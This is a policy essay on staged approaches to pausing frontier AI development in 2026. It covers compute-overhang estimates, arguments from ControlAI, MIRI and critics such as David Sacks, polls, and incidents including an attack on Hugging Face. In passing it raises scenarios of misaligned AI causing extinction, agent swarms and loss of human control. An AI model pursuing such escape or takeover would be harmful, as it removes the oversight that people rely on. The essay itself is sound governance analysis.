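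That is a good reason to avoid a fixed end date, but a very long pause has dangers too. It would have to survive many changes of government, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips. Alignment researchers would also have to work without the stronger models they might learn most from. These dangers are worth accepting if controlling superintelligence is nearly impossible at present, but if a few careful years would probably be enough, there is reason to prefer slower development.

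### Would progress jump when the limits lifted?

Critics of a pause worry about an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that developers could put to use all at once when the limits lifted. Suppose that during a two-year pause, computing power keeps doubling every six months and the computation needed to train an equally good model keeps falling by two-thirds each year. Developers would then have 16 times as much computing power and algorithms nine times as efficient, so their largest possible training run would be effectively 144 times as large as before the pause.

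They would then be roughly where they would have been with no pause, but they would not have built and studied the models in between. The safety work done in those two years would have to make up for that lost experience.

The jump would probably be smaller in practice. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs, and they couldn't check which new ideas worked on large models. Governments could also limit research or chip production. This table shows how much difference that would make. In the last column, members raise the limit gradually, letting the effective size of training runs double every six months. The research ban cuts progress to a tenth of its former rate, the upper end of Scher's guess.

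| What happens during a two-year pause | Growth in the largest possible training run | Time needed to release it gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 144 times | 3.6 years |
| Chips continue, but governments ban the research | 20 times | 2.2 years |
| Research continues, but nobody adds chips | 9 times | 1.6 years |
| Governments ban the research and nobody adds chips | 1.25 times | 2 months |

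Lifting the limit gradually largely answers the objection if the agreement is still working. Finke also envisages a series of small increases rather than a sudden end. Researchers could test each new generation of models before developers trained the next, and inspectors already in place could check that nobody skipped a step.

A pause may not end in an orderly way. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have a reason to use all its chips at once before its rivals did. Finke notes that developers who expected a time limit to expire could spend the last months of the pause preparing for a burst of development. Members could reduce this risk by limiting chip production during the pause. They could also agree before the pause began on a schedule for raising the limits, since nobody would yet know who would have the most chips at the end.

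## Do the early steps help or hinder the later ones?

Nobody has yet climbed from company promises to a global agreement. The case for trying rests on four premises, and the events of 2026 support some of them better than others:

1. Small steps are possible now. Anthropic gave METR's staff wide access within weeks of promising it, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days.
2. They build verification and trust. METR can see much of what Anthropic's own staff see, but when it reviewed OpenAI's systems it could not confirm that the company had fixed the weaknesses it found.
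3. They show that restraint is survivable. Both companies got through summer pauses of a few weeks, but neither has tried a pause of several months.
4. They leave machinery ready for a crisis. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but they have no joint plan for stopping anyone's training.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the fourth point when he told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*.

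The ladder could fail even if all four premises are true, because the argument also needs each step to make the next one more likely. Suppose each of the four moves between the five rungs has a 50% chance of success. The chance of getting from the first rung to the last is about 6%. If reaching each rung raises the chance of the next move to 80%, the total is 41%. If it makes people complacent and lowers that chance to 30%, the total is less than 1%.

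### Could half-measures relieve the pressure?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and news outlets around the world reported this as a call for a pause. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, disputes this in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It thinks Anthropic was deliberately vague, because vagueness lets a company sound worried to one audience and ambitious to another without committing to anything. When CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, he began by saying that the company would keep building. OpenAI published a similarly hedged essay a week later.

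A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* found some of its quotations selective. ControlAI had written that Clark avoided a question about losing control of AI, but Clark ended his answer by asking how people could keep control over huge fleets of AI scientists. The correction is fair, though it doesn't turn Anthropic's statement into a commitment.

Others distrusted Anthropic's June statement for the opposite reason, so it did badly as a way of building trust. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) took it as a real request for rivals to slow down, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think the statement was genuine.

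ControlAI also predicted that the companies' behavior would change little. That was partly wrong, since both later stopped some training and Anthropic has postponed its next flagship model. But most of those pauses followed accidents, so they don't show that the June statements had any effect.

Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, sets a harder test. Amadori works at ControlAI but was giving his own views. He argues that a plan for surviving superintelligence has to prevent three disasters:

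- **War.** A country that expects to lose the race attacks the leader before it is too late, and the fighting escalates, possibly to nuclear weapons.
- **Misaligned AI.** Developers cut corners to stay ahead and build something that kills everyone.
- **A permanent dictatorship.** Somebody keeps control of a superintelligence and uses it to rule the world. Even if a responsible company is about to build one, its government or a rival will probably seize the project first.

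All three come from the same pressure to develop advanced AI first. Embedded evaluators might help a little with the second but do nothing about the other two. A national law could make the third more likely if it gave one government control of the most advanced project. Only an agreement between the United States and China begins to address all three.

This test is a good way to judge the final stage of a strategy, but not its early steps. ControlAI's own work would fail it too, because informing the public and circulating a draft bill prevent none of the three disasters. Those activities are worthwhile if they lead to a ban, and a supporter of a staged approach can say the same about evaluators.

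The two sides disagree mainly about how much complacency the early steps cause. Suppose a serious incident gives a prepared government a 40% chance of reaching a working agreement and an unprepared one a 15% chance. Preparation still helps unless the complacency that comes with it lowers the 40% to below 15%. So far there is little sign of complacency among the public, though politicians may be easier to satisfy. In an October poll, taken after the White House Accord, most Republicans and most Democrats still thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

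ControlAI's Andrea Miotti goes further than Amadori, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the danger of extinction. That seems too strong, because a delay helps if researchers use the time well. Amadori gives a reason to doubt that they would. He points out that training AI with human feedback made models better behaved but also much more useful, which helped companies build more dangerous ones. He expects the same of other safety research while companies are racing. If he is right, most of the extra time from a slower race would be wasted. He would still accept a slowdown that every major power had agreed to.

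### Does partial adoption put the reckless in front?

Developers who worry about the danger are the most likely to slow down voluntarily. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that a partial halt could therefore leave the least cautious developers in the lead and make a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose three developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first. Two are careful and would each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they won. The third is reckless and would have a 30% chance. The risk of disaster is then about 17%. If the careful two stop, the reckless one wins and the risk rises to 30%. If their example persuades the third to stop too, the risk falls to 5%. Stopping therefore reduces the expected risk only if it has a better than 53% chance of persuading the third developer.

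A short delay risks much less. If it raises the reckless developer's chance of winning only from 33% to 40%, the risk when nobody follows is 18%, and the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of bringing in the third developer. This is the best argument for starting small, but a small delay may also be less persuasive.

A unilateral pause by one company might influence governments as well as rivals. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic is wrong to consider only who would overtake it. Governments paid attention when the company warned about its Mythos model, so they might pay even more attention if it paused. But Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, and foreign governments that don't share its fears might be puzzled. A pause would be more convincing if the company first tried every fix it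 could think of, then showed publicly why neither it nor anyone else could build the next model safely.

At the international level, MIRI proposes making it unattractive to stay outside the agreement and denying chips to countries that do. That could work against a small country, but the early steps include no comparable penalty. Anthropic can't cut off a rival's chips, so until governments act, a pause that only some companies have adopted depends almost entirely on persuasion.

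### Is there time to climb?

Arms-control treaties have taken years to negotiate, but Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. A president who suddenly became frightened of superintelligence might have only days to act. The closest precedent could then be the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers spent thirteen days choosing between an air strike, an invasion and a blockade, with poor information about Soviet intentions.

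If an AI crisis goes like that, it makes sense to prepare for a rough deal instead of perfecting a treaty:

1. Before the crisis, officials and researchers work out what the president could offer China, what to ask of American companies, and what to do if China refuses.
2. During the crisis, the two governments agree on a crude temporary limit. They check it with whatever they already have, such as spies, satellites, export records and inspectors.
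3. The limit gains time, and the crisis attracts money and experienced people. They build better verification and negotiate something more durable.

This changes which work is urgent. Tamper-proof chips and cryptographic proofs can wait, because a frightened government would not trust untested technology and would pay generously for it afterwards. Inspection procedures, chip counts and people with arms-control experience must be ready beforehand. Perhaps a hundred people now work seriously on verifying AI agreements.

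A rushed deal is also risky. During the Cuban missile crisis, American aircraft could photograph the missiles, and the Soviet Union could ship them home. An AI deal might have to cover what unreleased models do inside a company's own data centres, which aerial photographs can't show. Rules written in a panic might also remain after it passes, because those who benefit from them will resist changes. Much of the technology that isn't needed at the start would take years to develop, so a temporary limit might expire or fail before the technology was ready.

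Supporters of stages can accept most of this, because their argument doesn't require the world to take the steps one at a time. A hotline, trained evaluators and a list of large data centres would all be useful in a crisis, while a 14-day wait before using a new model would be useful only as practice. If time is short, the early steps to favour are those that would help a president on the first day of a crisis, even if they slow nobody down now.

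### Is the whole ladder a mistake?

Some critics oppose even the final goal of a global agreement. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* compares the July employees' letter to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised prompt cuts in emissions while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. The article predicts that an AI agreement would restrain only the United States, because satellites couldn't monitor China's progress. It also asks whether a cancer patient would have to go without a treatment because a committee thought progress was too fast.

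The Paris comparison is a good argument against the United States promising first and hoping that China follows. It is a weaker argument against a conditional commitment, under which the United States would slow only if China did. The complaint about inspection is stronger against a speed limit on AI self-improvement than against a ban on large training runs. A delay of a few months would harm some cancer patients, and a halt lasting decades would harm far more. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny should oppose both.

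David Sacks accepts the first step, a voluntary slowdown by companies, but rejects the later ones. When Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing, he told them to "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He reasoned that Anthropic and OpenAI set the frontier, so they could slow it without the government's permission. A day later he warned that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

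He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm that their products cause. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen this approach and that its strict rules start on 9 December. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent ordinary hacking and fraud. It works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for one that leaves no survivors to sue.

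Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". In the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way. But antitrust lawyers warn against exactly this kind of agreement, in which the two leading companies agree not to build a product. His advice works if each company slows separately, but then each has to trust the other to slow too.

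The investor Michael Burry says the appeals for a slowdown are self-serving because slower progress helps incumbents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* makes a similar complaint and raises concerns about open-source developers. Both are charges of regulatory capture, which could be true without reducing the danger.

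Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more influence on policy than most critics. He lobbied to let American chips into China and to preserve access to open-source AI, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026). Either policy would make a slowdown harder to enforce. In August, Trump told him by speakerphone, in front of an audience, "I'm with you all the way." Huang resigned in November, so opponents of chip controls have lost their best-connected advocate.

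The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) makes the simpler objection that humans are still here three years after the first pause letter. This is evidence against predictions of disaster by now, but it is weak evidence about the risk from models that can do most of the research on their successors, which the models of 2023 could not do.

### What could move a stage forward?

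Incidents have prompted companies to act most quickly, and they affect the public more when they resemble something people already fear. In the conversation with Schneider and colleagues, Sun says anger about data centres was building separately from worries about runaway AI until the Hugging Face attack brought the two together. Schneider adds that the attack looked like forty years of films about rogue machines, and that a chemical leak of similar severity would have attracted far less attention. A dangerous event might therefore lead to no action if the public finds it dull.

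Employees can also create a shock. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause. Until then he had wanted a new regulator, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). But Sanders and Casar had already introduced their ban, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence at about the time Coxon left, so the resignation publicized these proposals but can't have inspired them.

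Campaigners are trying to reach people who never read open letters. Team Human, which began on 3 October, recruited YouTube creators including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt to ask their audiences to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign, says the creators have a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) cautions that this is a count of subscriptions, not of separate people or signatures. The creators say nobody paid them to join, although the centre has sponsored some of their videos on AI safety. The campaign wants governments to track AI chips, restrict how developers build advanced systems and set up an international inspectorate. These demands aim directly at a global agreement, but a legislator who receives the petition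 can only vote on national measures.

Polls show wide support for slowing down and less for stopping:

| Poll, autumn 2026 | Main findings |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly |
| CBS News | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 57% call AI bad for society; 73% see a high risk of hacking, 65% of large job losses and 33% of human extinction |

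The first result comes from Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the second from CBS News (2026), *Will AI harm humans?*, and the third from The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against a slowdown, therefore seems to matter less to voters than to him.

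These opinions may not decide many votes. Sun doubted in September that anyone would treat AI as even a top-five issue. iDNES.cz reports that by late October AI and data centres had become important in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the White House. But a voter who opposes a nearby data centre may be thinking of electricity bills. If local opposition merely moved data centres abroad, American inspectors would find them harder to monitor.

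New capabilities can also cause alarm. In late November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof, but Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and said it couldn't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

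### Has any step pulled the next?

| Link | What happened in 2026 | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One company to its rivals | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did | OpenAI had to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack |
| Companies to the US government | The White House Accord included outside audits 17 days after Amodei's essay, and officials later set a deadline of 31 December | The same attack, and an election five weeks away |
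| The US government to a deal with China | The two countries agreed on AI talks in May, before Washington had limited its own developers | Ordinary summit diplomacy |
| The two powers to everyone else | Twenty countries and the EU called for controls on frontier models | There was no bilateral limit for them to copy |

The first two rows are the best evidence that early steps help later ones. Outside evaluation went from one company's promise to a government deadline in a few months, and Anthropic's example probably contributed. But the idea weakened from employee-like access to an audit, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The other two links don't show that the earlier step helped the later one, because the later step began before the earlier one was complete.

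Sacks evidently believes that early steps can lead to later ones. In August he called a proposed self-regulatory body for AI a "Trojan horse" that would begin with voluntary standards and end with compulsory ones, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that slowing down voluntarily would earn them goodwill for the next conversation about regulation. Opponents who expect early steps to lead to stricter ones may resist even harmless first steps.

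Some steps have already made the next one harder. Executives' public support for Amodei's essay became evidence in the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit. China's state-run Global Times, in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that accusation easy by calling for tighter chip controls.

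Outside shocks explain more of the movement, especially the actual halts to training. But the Hugging Face attack doesn't fully explain what followed. It gave every developer a reason to improve security, yet the companies settled on embedded evaluators, an idea Amodei had already worked out in some detail. Earlier preparation may determine what people do once an incident prompts them to act.

It would be easier to separate the influence of earlier steps from that of accidents if others copied a step during a period without a serious accident. Anthropic's current training delay offers a test. If a rival postponed a training run before the next serious accident, that would be the clearest evidence so far that one company's restraint encourages another's.
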